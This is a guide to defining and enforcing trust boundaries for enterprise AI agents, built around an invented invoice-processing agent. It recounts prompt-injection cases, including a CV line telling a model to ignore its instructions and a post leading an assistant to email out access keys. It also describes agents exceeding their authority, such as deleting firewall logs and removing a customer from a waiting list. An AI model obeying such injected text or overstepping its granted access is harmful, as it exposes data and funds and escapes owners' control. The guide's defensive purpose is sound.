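# Explicit trust boundaries for AI agents: setting limits on identity, data access, autonomy and runtime behaviour, and passing enterprise security review

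## What a trust boundary is, and why AI agents make it harder to draw

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal. It does this with tools, which are functions or services it can call, such as a database query or a payment request. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and process paperwork, most of which requires access to the company's own systems. A trust boundary is a line in a system where the level of trust changes, so the system has to check whatever crosses it. Security engineers drew these boundaries around ordinary programs long before agents existed.

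In a public request for information on agent security in January 2026, the US standards agency NIST (2026) described an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model its tools. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement among the replies that the fundamental principles of security still hold but need adapting for agents.

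### The parts of an agent, and one task from start to finish

The model is usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces a continuation of it. The harness is the software that connects the model to its instructions, context, tools and execution environment. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, separates the harness from the environment, meaning the files, browsers and databases the agent acts on. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) uses "harness" for the instructions and guardrails the model works under, while Liu and OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) use it for the whole connecting layer. The wider sense suits security work better because that layer turns the model's text into actions. OpenAI points out that a harness does not isolate anything by itself. If it runs on a laptop with open access to the disk, the agent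 can probably reach the disk too.

An agent usually has memory, which is whatever the harness stores and later feeds back to the model, such as conversation history, notes from earlier runs and files of standing instructions. Anyone who edits one of those files changes how the agent behaves, without retraining the model. The agent also has credentials, the keys or tokens other systems use to recognise a caller. OpenAI advises companies to keep long-lived credentials out of the text the model reads.

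Take an invented manufacturer that uses an agent to handle supplier invoices. One run goes roughly like this:

1. A supplier's email arrives with an invoice attached. The harness puts together a prompt from its standing instructions, the email, the text of the invoice and any relevant notes from memory.
2. The model answers with a tool call, a structured piece of text that names a tool and its inputs: look up this purchase order.
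3. The harness parses the call, applies whatever permission rules it has, and sends the query to the accounting system with the agent's credential.
4. The accounting system accepts or rejects the credential and returns the order. The harness adds the result to the text the model reads next.
5. The cycle repeats for the supplier's record and the delivery note, until the model proposes a payment request and the payment system carries it out.
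6. The harness stores the sequence of calls and results, so that someone can reconstruct the run later.

The model has no direct access to the bank. Every effect passes through the harness and then through the system that receives the request. A company can place a check at either point, but it cannot assume that one is already there. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited three agent toolkits and found that by default they control which tools an agent has, but do not check whether a particular call, with its amount and payee, is authorised.

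### Trust boundaries in ordinary software

The term comes from threat modelling, in which a team draws its system and works out how an attacker might abuse it. The drawing shows components and the data flowing between them, often with trust boundaries marked as dashed red lines. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* gives examples such as the line between the public internet and a private network, or between two virtual machines. Microsoft's *Evaluate application threats with threat modeling* requires authentication (checking who is calling), authorization (checking whether that caller may do this) and validation (checking whether the data is what it should be) for every data flow that crosses a boundary.

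For example, a customer's browser sends a request for order 1001 to an online shop's web application. The company does not control the browser, so the request crosses a trust boundary when it arrives, and the application has to establish who the customer is and whether the order is hers. There is a second boundary between the application and its database. Microsoft's *Template* for modelling web applications lists this boundary as typical, with the database server trusting calls from the application's identity. If the application does not check whose order it is, the database will return a stranger's order because the query came from an account it accepts.

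Adam Shostack, who wrote a standard textbook on threat modelling, has dropped "trust" from "trust boundary" in the book's new edition because some learners got stuck on what the word meant. Shostack + Friends' *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries (Threat Model Thursday)* also notes that people use "boundary" to mean where the line runs, the policy that should hold there, or the technical system that enforces the policy. This ambiguity matters for agents because it is easy to draw the line and write the policy, then find that no system enforces it.

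*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, highlights two trust boundaries in an agent. The first is where outside content, such as web pages and emails, enters the text the model reads. The survey recommends treating this content as hostile. The second is where the model's output passes to the tools. Here the survey classes the model as an "untrusted code generator", whose output needs validation before anything runs it. In the invoice agent, the supplier's email crosses the first boundary and the payment request crosses the second.

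### Principals, delegation and least privilege

Each check at a trust boundary applies to a principal, which is a person, organisation or program that a system can identify and grant permissions to. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, calls the principal "the unit of accountability". If the invoice agent logs in with a clerk's password, the accounting system treats the agent and the clerk as one principal when they should be two, and nobody can tell from its logs which of them approved a payment.

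Delegation is one principal giving another the authority to act on its behalf, within limits. When the accounts team delegates invoice matching to the agent, it does not also delegate the right to hire staff or sign leases, even if the team's manager holds those rights. Least privilege is the rule that a principal gets only the access its task needs. NIST's *least privilege* glossary entry already covers "processes acting on behalf of users", so it applies to agents. The practical difficulty is knowing what access an agent's task needs, which is less obvious than it sounds.

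### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) illustrates a well-known way delegation can go wrong with a "nearly true story" about a compiler, a program that translates source code, on a commercial time-sharing system. The operators gave the compiler permission to write files in its home directory so that it could record statistics on its use. The same directory held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

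Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, its own permissions and those of the user who ran it, which it had no way to keep apart. A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone with fewer rights can misuse to do what they could not do themselves.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance issued in May 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies from the other Five Eyes countries (the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom), describes an agent version of the confused deputy problem. In its example, an organisation gives an agent broad write access across the file system so that it can install software patches on company devices. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a security patch on every machine and adds, "while you are at it, please clean up the firewall logs".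 The agent patches the machines and deletes the logs, because its own permissions allow the deletion and nothing checks whether the insider has the right to request it. The guidance lists this case under behaviour risks and uses the term "confused deputy" for a different example, a procurement agent, but the patching agent fits its definition just as well.

The condition can be stated exactly. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses a set R of permitted pairs, where (s, t) ∈ R means that s may access t. An agent acting for a user on some target is a confused deputy when

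(user, target) ∉ R, but (agent, target) ∈ R.

In the paper's example, an employee who has no access to the personnel database asks an agent to show all salaries. The agent has access, so it answers. The patching case has the same form, with the firewall logs as the target. Removing the write access that patching never needed would have saved the logs, and so would making the agent act with the rights of whoever is asking.

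### When the text gives the orders

Checking the user's rights works as long as the instructions come from the user, which is not guaranteed with a language model. Prompt injection is text that the agent reads and the model wrongly treats as an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may follow it.

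David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets the user's input as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard, because they only predict the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far, and instructions and data arrive in the same stream. Developers can make attacks harder by training models to prioritise the real instructions and by marking the data as data. But in December 2025 he argued that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and called the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". The problem persisted in 2026, when *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) ran four automated attack services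 against ten open-source agent applications and verified policy violations at rates of 21.0% to 25.4%.

Suppose a supplier's invoice contains a hidden line asking for payment to a new account. The clerk who started the run and the agent are both allowed to approve payments, so the payment passes the formal test above if the clerk counts as the user. It fails only if the supplier counts as the one giving the order, and the model cannot reliably tell the two apart. David C passes on a rule from an online discussion: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Applied literally, the rule would leave the invoice agent with the rights of a supplier, who cannot pay anyone. That is probably too strict for a business to use as it stands, but the rule does identify the problem, which is that this agent's whole job is to act on what outsiders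 send it.

### An employee, a program and an agent

OpenAI compares how an employee, conventional software and an agent handle the same invoice work. The employee checks the invoice against the purchase order and escalates anything odd. Conventional software applies fixed rules and stops when the input falls outside them. An agent interprets the invoice and related correspondence, chooses which tools to use, and adapts when information is missing.

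An employee, a conventional program and an agent handle a routine invoice in much the same way. They differ when a document-signing subscription that invoice processing depends on is about to lapse. The employee recognises that renewing it is a new commitment and asks first. The conventional program has no rule for renewals and stops. The agent may infer that renewing the subscription serves its task, and try to pay. If the vendor is on the approved list and the amount is under the limit, each component permits the payment, even though nobody authorised the agent to enter into a contract. OpenAI's remedy is to limit the agent's authority to its task and require independent approval for anything that creates a new commitment.

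The comparison makes employees and conventional programs look a little safer than they are. Employees do pay fraudulent invoices, and Hardy's compiler was conventional software that destroyed the billing file by following its rules. The cases differ in how much a designer can know in advance. Hardy wrote that finding the compiler's flaw would have meant examining every situation in which it wrote a file. That is tedious, but those situations can be listed, and a patient engineer could check them all.

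An agent has no such list. Liu contrasts a workflow, where the developer scripts the steps and the model fills in some of them, with an agent, where the developer specifies only the conditions under which the model may choose its own steps. In a harmless example from Anthropic, its Claude model is submitting receipts from a business trip when the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. Claude does not know the cap, so it may ask whether to fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive. This is sensible, but it means that a task that began with a few photographs of receipts now involves a shared drive, a connection that may not have been on anybody's diagram.

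Many production systems run a scripted process that uses an agent for a few of its steps. Trust boundaries are easier to draw in these systems because the script fixes at least some of them.

### Explicit boundaries and implicit access

If nobody can list an agent's steps beforehand, the limits have to hold whatever steps it picks. An explicit boundary is a written limit that a named owner has approved and a component outside the model enforces. Implicit access is access that an agent has through an inherited account, a broad connector or old permissions, without anyone having decided to grant it. Hardy's compiler had implicit access to the billing file. The operators meant to let it write statistics, but the permission also covered the rest of the directory.

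The terms are not exact opposites, since one describes a limit and the other describes access. Some awkward cases show where the edges are.

A limit that exists only in the prompt is not an explicit boundary, even if it is written down and a manager has approved it. Anthropic mentions instructions telling the agent to flag any expense over a hundred dollars, or never to submit one without the user's confirmation. Only the model applies these rules, and a line of injected text can make it ignore them. They are still worth having, because an agent that usually follows them will less often reach the limits enforced outside the model. OpenAI, whose own products depend on such instructions, calls them "a weak defense" when they stand alone. A rule like this becomes an explicit boundary if the expense system itself rejects unconfirmed claims over a hundred dollars.

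Organisations also knowingly approve broad permissions. In a scenario that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners label "confused deputy", an organisation gives a procurement agent wide access to financial systems, email and contract repositories to reduce friction, and evaluates the permissions only at deployment. Because somebody decided this, the access is not implicit on the first day. If it is also documented, with a named owner, and the systems enforce its outer edge, it counts as an explicit boundary, although it is too broad to pass the test of least privilege. Because the boundary is explicit, a reviewer can object to it. Over time, however, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output and trust its actions, which nobody approved. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow can modify contracts and approve payments without setting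 off an alert.

The opposite case is a narrow permission that nobody documented. Suppose the invoice agent runs under an account left over from a retired script, and the account can read one table of cost centres. The table holds little of interest, the database enforces the read-only restriction, and the agent may even need the access. The access is still implicit because nobody decided that the agent should have it. (If a manager agreed to it verbally and left no record, the definition strictly does not apply, but a reviewer cannot tell the difference and would be wise to treat it the same way.) Fixing this takes only a line in a document and an owner's approval. Leaving it alone is risky mainly because permissions change. OpenAI warns that an update may add a write action to a connector that can only read today. Without a record of what the connector was supposed to do, nobody has anything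 to compare the new version with.

### Four kinds of limit, and the review that judges them

An agent needs explicit boundaries of four kinds. For the invoice agent they might look like this:

| Kind of limit | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who is acting, and for whom | The agent has its own account and acts for the accounts team |
| Data access | What it may read, and where it may send it | Invoices, purchase orders and supplier records, but no payroll |
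| Autonomy | What it may do without asking | It matches invoices; a person decides on any change of bank details |
| Runtime behaviour | What stops it if it goes further | The payment system refuses unapproved payees, and staff can halt a run |

OpenAI divides the problem slightly differently. It wants every access request to establish who is acting, on whose behalf, for what purpose and within what bounds, and how another system can verify this. Purpose and bounds cover both data and autonomy, and every row of the table requires verification.

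In a security review, an organisation decides whether a system may go into use, and on what conditions. Threat modelling often supplies much of the material. Microsoft recommends inviting to a modelling session the engineers who build and test the system, product owners who can weigh risk against business goals, security analysts, and people who are good at breaking software. It suggests setting aside at least two hours; participants usually spend the first agreeing on what the system does. An agent that pays suppliers also calls for someone from finance who knows which payments commit the company to something. If the company is buying the agent from a vendor, its legal, privacy and procurement staff will normally want a say. The agent's future owner should also attend, since that person will be accountable for its limits once it is running.

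## Mapping what the agent can reach and drafting the boundary specification

A company cannot set limits on access it does not know about, so the work starts with a map. The procedure has four steps:

1. List the agents in use, with an owner for each.
2. For each agent, list its data, tools and credentials, and the destinations it can send things to.
3. Trace every path from text that an outsider could have written to an effect that matters.
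4. Mark where a control that the agent cannot influence cuts the path.

The map is then the basis for a boundary specification, a document that states an agent's four kinds of limit, who owns them and what enforces each one. Ideally, the specification is also machine-readable.

### Listing the agents and what they hold

OpenAI advises companies to keep an inventory of both pilot and production agents. Each entry records the agent's accountable owner, its business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. Pilots belong in the inventory because they may well run on the login of whoever built them.

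The inventory goes out of date as soon as somebody starts another agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend periodically checking the register against the agents actually running, and denying access to any agent or key missing from it. Denying access probably helps more than the periodic checks, because it gives people a reason to register their agents.

For the second step, *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) lists the places to look in a typical company: source code, issue trackers, the internal knowledge base, customer records, the data warehouse, team chat, internal and external email, environments for running code, the public internet, and files that users upload. Email, chat and the internet need two entries each, because an agent can both read from them and send through them.

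The map should record everything a credential allows, even if the agent is supposed to use less. *Mapping the Agent Before Anyone Attacks It* (Stevens, 2026) describes an agent that reads support tickets, queries a company's data warehouse and emails the answers. It reaches the warehouse through a Google server whose documentation listed six tools in October 2026, only one of which can change data. The agent is meant to use a read-only query tool. Stevens relies on the cloud account's permissions to block the tool that can change data, because a check inside the agent's own process restrains a misled model but not other code running there, which may be able to use any credential the agent holds. Until those permissions block changes, the map should show that the agent can change the warehouse.

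### Tools that are harmless on their own

Stevens observes that companies usually review such an agent one tool at a time. Each tool has an owner and an access review, but often nobody owns the chain between the tools. A customer who writes a support ticket may be able to influence which data the agent looks up and who receives the answer.

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) gives a worked example. A user asks an assistant for the latest social media posts about a security conference, and the assistant fetches them with its search tool. One post contains instructions for any AI assistant reading it to open a local configuration file and forward the contents to an outside address for a "security audit". The assistant opens the file, which contains access keys, with its file reader and sends the contents with its email tool. All three tools work as designed, and the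 attacker only has to publish a post.

The same researchers surveyed 12,230 tools on 1,360 public servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. They found that 8.7% of the tools and 27.2% of the servers could be used in such an attack. These figures describe publicly available tools, and a company's own exposure depends on which tools it combines. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes a pairing that many companies would have. A database query tool and an email tool may each comply with policy, but together they can send confidential records to a stranger.

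Teams can quickly check an agent for dangerous combinations of properties. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* widens the last property to include changing state, and says an agent should have at most two of the three in one session until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. The wider wording matters for payments, since a thief can divert a payment without extracting any data.

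An invoice agent has all three properties on every ordinary run, so the test flags it immediately. However, the test does not show where a control should go, and finding that out requires tracing the actual paths.

### Tracing the paths

Each path begins with a piece of text, and the map should record who could have written it, because where the company stores the text is a poor guide to who wrote it. In Stevens's example, outsiders' text reaches the agent through the ticketing system and the document store, as expected, but also through customer-written fields in the company's own data warehouse.

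From there, OpenAI recommends tracing the path to the action the agent might request and the system it would affect, then identifying the independent boundary that limits the effect. A control is independent if the text on the path cannot influence it. For example, a payment system that compares each amount with the purchase order is independent. A second model that reviews the same invoice is only partly independent, because one hidden line of text may fool both models. OpenAI accepts such advisory checks as a supplement, but never as the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically.

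A team can map what one agent can reach on a whiteboard, but mapping dozens of agents requires software. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that builds the map from records. Its plugin for OpenClaw, an agent with access to files, memory and email, lists the agent's capabilities, logs what it does, and links each behaviour to the capability behind it. An auditor can trace forward from a suspicious event to see whether it affected later decisions, stored memory or other agents. The logged part of the map contains only paths the agent has already taken, so somebody still has to consider the paths it could take.

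### Reachable surface, blast radius and maximum completed effect

OpenAI defines three terms for summing up such a map:

- The **reachable surface** is everything within the agent's reach: data, systems, possible actions, and places it can send things.
- The **blast radius** (OpenAI writes "effective blast radius") is the harm still possible after the enforced controls have done their work.
- The **maximum completed effect** is the most serious result the agent can bring about by itself, before a separate decision has to be made by someone or something else.

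OpenAI's example is an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Its reachable surface is broad because it can read sensitive records and prepare messages to outsiders. If a person has to approve each message, the agent can no longer complete a disclosure by that route. But it can still read the records, and the data might leave by another permitted route. An approval gate can therefore lower the maximum completed effect considerably while leaving much of the blast radius in place.

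### The invoice agent, mapped twice

The hypothetical manufacturer receives 2,000 supplier invoices a month, about 95 per working day. Its agent needs access to a mailbox, purchase orders, vendor records and a payment queue. The quickest way to get it working is to run it under the finance manager's account, which already has access to all four.

| | Under the finance manager's account | As the task requires |
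|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | All of the manager's mail, including salary matters; can write to anyone | The shared invoice mailbox; can reply to suppliers |
| Purchase orders | Read, create and approve, for every department | Read |
| Vendor records | Read, create and change, including bank details | Read |
| Payment queue | Add requests and release payments of up to £50,000 each | Add requests |
| Everything else | Payroll, management accounts, contracts, the document-signing service | Nothing |

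An invoice agent may be able to read payroll data only because the account it runs under can. This is implicit access, since nobody decided the agent should have it. It also makes the agent a confused deputy, because any clerk who can query it could obtain payroll data they are not allowed to see. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent's company-wide credentials let developers obtain source code that they could not open themselves.

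Under the manager's account, a hidden line in one invoice could lead the agent to replace a supplier's bank details and release £50,000 to the new account, with no second decision anywhere on the way. That is the maximum completed effect. The blast radius is larger, because the £50,000 ceiling applies to each payment and nothing limits how many there are. (A company that gives vendor records and payments to different people would already have one cut on this path. This one does not.)

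The narrower map still leaves paths to trace. Each begins with the text of an invoice:

1. *The agent changes a supplier's bank details, and the payment goes to a thief.* The narrower access cuts this path, because the agent's credential can no longer write to vendor records.
2. *The agent requests an inflated or duplicate payment.* The payment system can cut this path by comparing each request with the purchase order and with earlier payments, if someone sets it up to do so.
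3. *The agent looks up another supplier's purchase orders and puts the prices in a reply to the sender.* Reading orders is harmless and so is answering a supplier, but together they hand one supplier its competitor's prices. Nothing cuts this path yet.
4. *The agent saves a misleading note to its memory and acts on it when it handles a later invoice.* Nothing cuts this path either.

If a person releases every payment, the worst thing the agent can complete alone is probably the price leak. If the payment system automatically releases payments up to a threshold, the agent could also complete a wrong payment up to that amount. The company cannot set a final figure for the maximum completed effect until it decides where the approval gates go.

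### The boundary specification

The form below has a row for each thing a reviewer needs to know. The company fills in the last two columns as it sets the agent's identity, data, autonomy and runtime limits.

| Field | What the entry states | Entry | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The task, and nearby tasks that it excludes | | |
| Owner | The named person who answers for the agent | | |
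| Identity | The agent's own account, and whom it acts for | | |
| Data | What it may read, what it may keep, where it may send it | | |
| Permitted actions | Each action, with the system it affects | | |
| Forbidden actions | Effects it must never cause, by any route | | |
| Approval gates | Which actions wait, and who decides | | |
| Runtime limits | Ceilings on amounts, number of actions, time and cost | | |
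| Stop procedure | Who can halt it, how, and how they withdraw its access | | |
| Expiry | The date on which the approval lapses | | |
| Changes that reopen review | Events that suspend the approval before that date | | |

The wording of the purpose affects every other entry. "Handle accounts payable" would arguably cover renewing the document-signing subscription that the agent relies on, whereas "Match supplier invoices to purchase orders and deliveries, and queue those that match for payment" would not. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) proposes a similar document called a "behavior contract", which is limited to a single consequential decision with one trigger, one authority boundary and one accountable owner. By that standard, an agent that also registered new suppliers would need a second contract.

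The specification lists forbidden actions as well as permitted ones because an agent can combine permitted actions to produce a forbidden result. For example, it could disclose one supplier's prices to another using only permitted actions, and a reviewer who sees only the permitted list may miss that possibility. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also ask for explicit "do-not-do" rules alongside clear, constrained objectives.

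The "Enforced by" column departs from Song, who keeps tool names and gateway settings out of the contract. Song puts them in separate engineering files that refer to the contract's numbered rules, so engineers can rename a tool without reopening an approved document. That makes maintenance easier, but a security reviewer has to see that something enforces each limit. Naming the system but not the setting ("the payment system rejects it") should meet both needs. Two more of Song's rules are easy to adopt. A rule keeps its number even after it is retired, so old logs still make sense, and the review sets the document's status, so an author cannot mark a draft as approved.

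For the last row, OpenAI would reopen the review when an agent gains tools, data access, autonomy or a new execution environment that could change its impact. Song also includes changes that start outside the company, such as a provider retiring a model version. The replacement counts as a new release that needs checking, even if the company's own code hasn't changed.

### A formal version: the operational envelope

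Luong Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, express an agent's limits as a mathematical object, the operational envelope:

E = ⟨Π, Σ, Φ, Γ, Λ⟩

Their example is an agent that looks for signs of money laundering at a financial technology company.

- **Π, the permission boundary**, is the set of actions the agent may perform. This one may flag suspicious activity, file two kinds of report and escalate. It may not approve a loan or execute a trade.
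- **Σ, the domain scope**, is the set of subjects it may reason about: money laundering, customer identity checks and sanctions.
- **Φ, the safety properties**, are conditions that must hold in every run, such as never telling customers that the company has filed a suspicious activity report about them.
- **Γ, the governance constraints**, are the regulations that bound its decisions, here mostly US federal rules on financial reporting.
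- **Λ, the autonomy level**, is one of four steps from suggesting actions to acting alone.

A record of a run consists of states s and actions a. The run complies with the envelope if, at every step i,

aᵢ ∈ Π, domain(sᵢ) ⊆ Σ, φ(sᵢ) holds for every φ in Φ, and γ(sᵢ, aᵢ) holds for every γ in Γ.

In words, the agent took only permitted actions, stayed on permitted subjects, and broke no safety property or regulation.

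Unlike with a plain document, a program can run the test over a log, and the writer has to decide whether an action is in Π or out of it. Luong Tuan and Sanyal also propose a Trust Certificate, a signed record that ties the envelope and the test results to one version of the agent's code, model and rulebook. Any change to one of them voids the certificate. A plain document can contain the same rule, but somebody has to notice the change to apply it.

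The test's compliance condition leaves out Λ, even though Λ is part of the envelope, so an agent that acted without waiting for required approval would still pass unless another condition happens to cover approval. The test also covers only one step at a time. Reading a purchase order and replying to a supplier are both in Π, so the price leak passes too, unless the state keeps a record of what the agent has read and a safety property refers to it. The paper does propose a temporal logic that can express rules about sequences, such as a rule that a transaction above $10,000 must eventually lead to a report. The envelope has no entry for the agent's owner, its account, its destinations or how to stop it, so a company would still need the rest of the form.

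The paper's method for deriving Π also needs care. It takes the permitted actions from the approval authority of a role in the company's ontology, a structured description of an industry's roles, concepts and rules. Deriving the invoice agent's envelope from the finance manager's role would therefore reproduce the broad map with a formal definition. The company has to define a narrow role first, and the mathematics does not help with that.

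The paper's experiment tested whether an ontology helps a model write better test scenarios, a question related to the envelope but not a test of the envelope itself. The researchers compared four prompts, which gave the model the agent's role and industry alone, a grid of invented user personas, extracts of text from the ontology, or the structured ontology itself. They generated 1,800 scenarios across US financial technology, insurance and healthcare and Vietnamese banking and insurance, and checked them against 125 regulatory requirements.

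Scenarios generated from the structured ontology covered 48.3% of the requirements, compared with 33.1% for those generated from personas. The gap was similar with two other models. But scenarios generated from the role and industry alone covered about 41%, and those from text extracts about 45%, and the ontology's lead over these two was not significant after statistical correction. In tests on agents with planted faults, the ontology's scenarios caught 40% of the faults, the lowest share of the four sets, although the differences were not significant.

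This is weak support for the certificate. Its rules require tests that cover at least 95% of the applicable regulations, about twice what the best method achieved, and no agent in the pilot reached the 95% pass rate needed for approval. The deployment gate that would enforce the verdict is still a proposal. The same model wrote and judged the scenarios in the main run, and one author designed both the ontology and the checklist. The paper discloses that Luong Tuan also founded the company that develops the platform. The experiment did not address whether an envelope keeps a working agent inside its limits. The definition is still useful for thinking precisely about limits.

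### The Agentic Trust Framework's five questions

Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) takes the opposite approach and reduces the subject to questions that a manager could ask:

- **Identity:** "Who are you?"
- **Behavior:** "What are you doing?"
- **Data governance:** "What are you eating? What are you serving?"
- **Segmentation:** "Where can you go?"
- **Incident response:** "What if you go rogue?"

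Each question comes with requirements, several of which fill gaps in the operational envelope. The identity requirements include a documented owner and a declared purpose. Those for segmentation include lists of permitted resources and actions, and caps on operations per period, the impact of any one action, and cumulative impact. Those for incident response include a manual kill switch that works in under a second.

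The five questions put more emphasis on monitoring the agent than the form does, and less on delegation. "What are you doing?" is about logs, normal patterns of activity and departures from them. The framework covers who owns the agent, but none of its listed requirements is to identify whom the agent is acting for in a particular run, which OpenAI wants every access request to establish. Autonomy is also outside the five questions, in a separate series of levels that an agent moves up over time.

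Answering the identity question also requires a machine-readable list of the capabilities an agent claims to have. If the invoice agent runs under the finance manager's account, it could truthfully claim to match invoices, and the list would omit its access to payroll. The five questions are a good agenda for a first meeting, as long as the answers come from the map of what the agent can reach.

### Limits without a list of steps

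One objection to this approach is that nobody can list a useful agent's steps in advance, and a specification that tried to would either reduce the agent to a script or be wrong within a week.

A limit can apply to an agent's effects and resources without prescribing its steps. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) formalises this with a contract that specifies a list of tools and a region of permitted system states. Any state outside the region is a breach. For the invoice agent, the permitted states might be those in which each queued payment matches an open purchase order, goes to the account in the vendor record, and keeps the total paid within the order's value. The agent can still read emails in any order and check the delivery note twice or not at all.

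*Agent Contracts* (2026) sets explicit limits on resources and time, also without prescribing the steps an agent must take. Song specifies a class of acceptable outcomes, any of which satisfies the contract, and these can include declining to decide or passing the case to a person. Song illustrates the method with constructed cases but has not tested it in a controlled experiment, so the evidence that such contracts work in practice is still weak. The method still answers the objection reasonably well.

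The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention in August to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user. The assistant reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. A limit that let the assistant change only its own user's bookings would have prevented the removal, even though probably nobody would have thought to write a rule against removing people from waiting lists. That limit would not have stopped the early reservations, which needed a separate limit on dates, and the booking system was the right place to enforce it.

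Limits on individual actions can miss losses that add up across many of them. Suppose the payment system tolerates a difference of up to £40 between an invoice and its purchase order, so that staff don't have to chase small delivery charges. An agent that overpaid every invoice by £40 would lose the company £80,000 a month, even though each payment was within the limit. A cap on the monthly total of these differences would catch this, but someone has to anticipate the need for it.

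Another difficulty with task-dependent limits is that something has to determine what the task is. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* uses a language model to classify an agent's current task and adjusts the agent's permissions to match. The paper acknowledges as limitations its assumptions that the classifier is trustworthy and that tasks do not gradually widen. The renewal of the document-signing subscription would test both assumptions.

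An agent can make mistakes while staying within its limits. Luong Tuan and Sanyal describe a trial at a Vietnamese bank of an agent that screened new customers for money laundering risks. The agent missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a badly configured rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Screening customers was its job, and it was allowed to clear anyone who appeared to match nobody on the list. A tighter boundary would not have helped, because the agent was doing a permitted task badly. The bank found the mistake by testing.

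## Giving the agent its own identity

A payment system can apply stricter rules to an agent than to the finance manager only if it can tell the two apart. The company should therefore fill in the identity row of the boundary specification before it sets the other limits. The row states which account the agent uses, on whose behalf it acts, and how another system can check both.

### Four ways to identify an agent

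A company can let an agent log in as a member of staff, put it on a service account (one that belongs to software instead of a person) shared with other programs, or give it its own account. An agent with its own account may act for a named user or for the organisation as a whole.

| | Accountability | Revocation | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own login | Logs show the user, whoever acted | Locks out the user too | Everything the user can reach |
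| A shared service account | Logs show the account, but not which program used it | Breaks every program on the account | Everything any of those programs needs |
| Its own identity, acting for a named user | Logs show both the agent and the user | Stops the agent; the user carries on working | What the company grants the agent, and no more than the user may do if the company so chooses |
| Its own identity, acting for the organisation | Logs show the agent; its owner answers for it | Stops the agent | What the company grants the agent |

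In *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, Bradshaw (2026) imagines a team on a tight deadline that puts a procurement agent on an existing shared service account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find that the agent has bought items outside company policy, awarded contracts without competition and renewed others at outdated prices. It has also changed suppliers' bank details during a data "fix" that the finance system approved automatically. Investigators have to reconstruct what happened from chat traces, fragments of prompts and tool logs.

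A separate account would have made the investigation easier and given the company an account it could switch off. It would not have prevented the changes to the bank details, because a new account with the same permissions could have made them too.

The invoice agent needs to act for a named user on some runs and for the organisation on others. If a clerk starts it on a batch of invoices, the records should show both the clerk and the agent. An incoming email may also start it at night, when nobody is signed in. Recording a clerk's name for those runs would be false, so the agent acts for the accounts team and its named owner is responsible for the result.

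SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), a reply to NIST from a company that sells digital credentials, recommends separating a lasting identity from temporary permissions. The agent receives permissions for one task or session at a time but keeps the same identity, so an auditor can compare its work across months. OpenAI would also record the agent's software, the running copy that did the work, and the task. These details matter when, for example, only the copies started after a faulty update misbehaved.

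### Shared logins, long-lived keys and local accounts

Letting an agent use a person's identity is usually the quickest way to get it working. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, describes several habits of this kind that have caused problems in identity management for decades. NIST drew its topics from public comments and conversations with people in the field, and the post gives no figures for how common each habit is.

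The first habit is sharing credentials. If the invoice agent uses a clerk's password and a payment goes wrong, the clerk can blame the agent, and the company cannot prove otherwise. The system lacks what security engineers call non-repudiation, which means that people cannot credibly deny what they did. NIST calls it a core requirement for financial transactions and health records.

Companies also give agents long-lived API keys, which may keep working for years after an agent's two-minute run. An API key is a fixed string of characters that a program sends with each request to a service. The key does not prove who is sending it, so anyone who copies it can make requests that look the same in the logs. People often leave these keys unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs.

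NIST warns that even an agent with narrow permissions may find an abandoned credential and use it to gain more access. The invoice agent's limits therefore depend partly on how well the company manages credentials unrelated to invoices.

The third habit is running an agent on an employee's computer under the employee's own account. This is convenient for writing software or preparing documents, but the agent can then do almost anything the employee can, and the computer attributes its commands to the employee, who may not have understood or agreed to them. Local agents are also hard to list in a central register, and their keys are usually stored in local files. NIST expects people to keep using local agents and suggests running them in a hardened harness or a sandbox, an isolated environment with access to only a few chosen resources.

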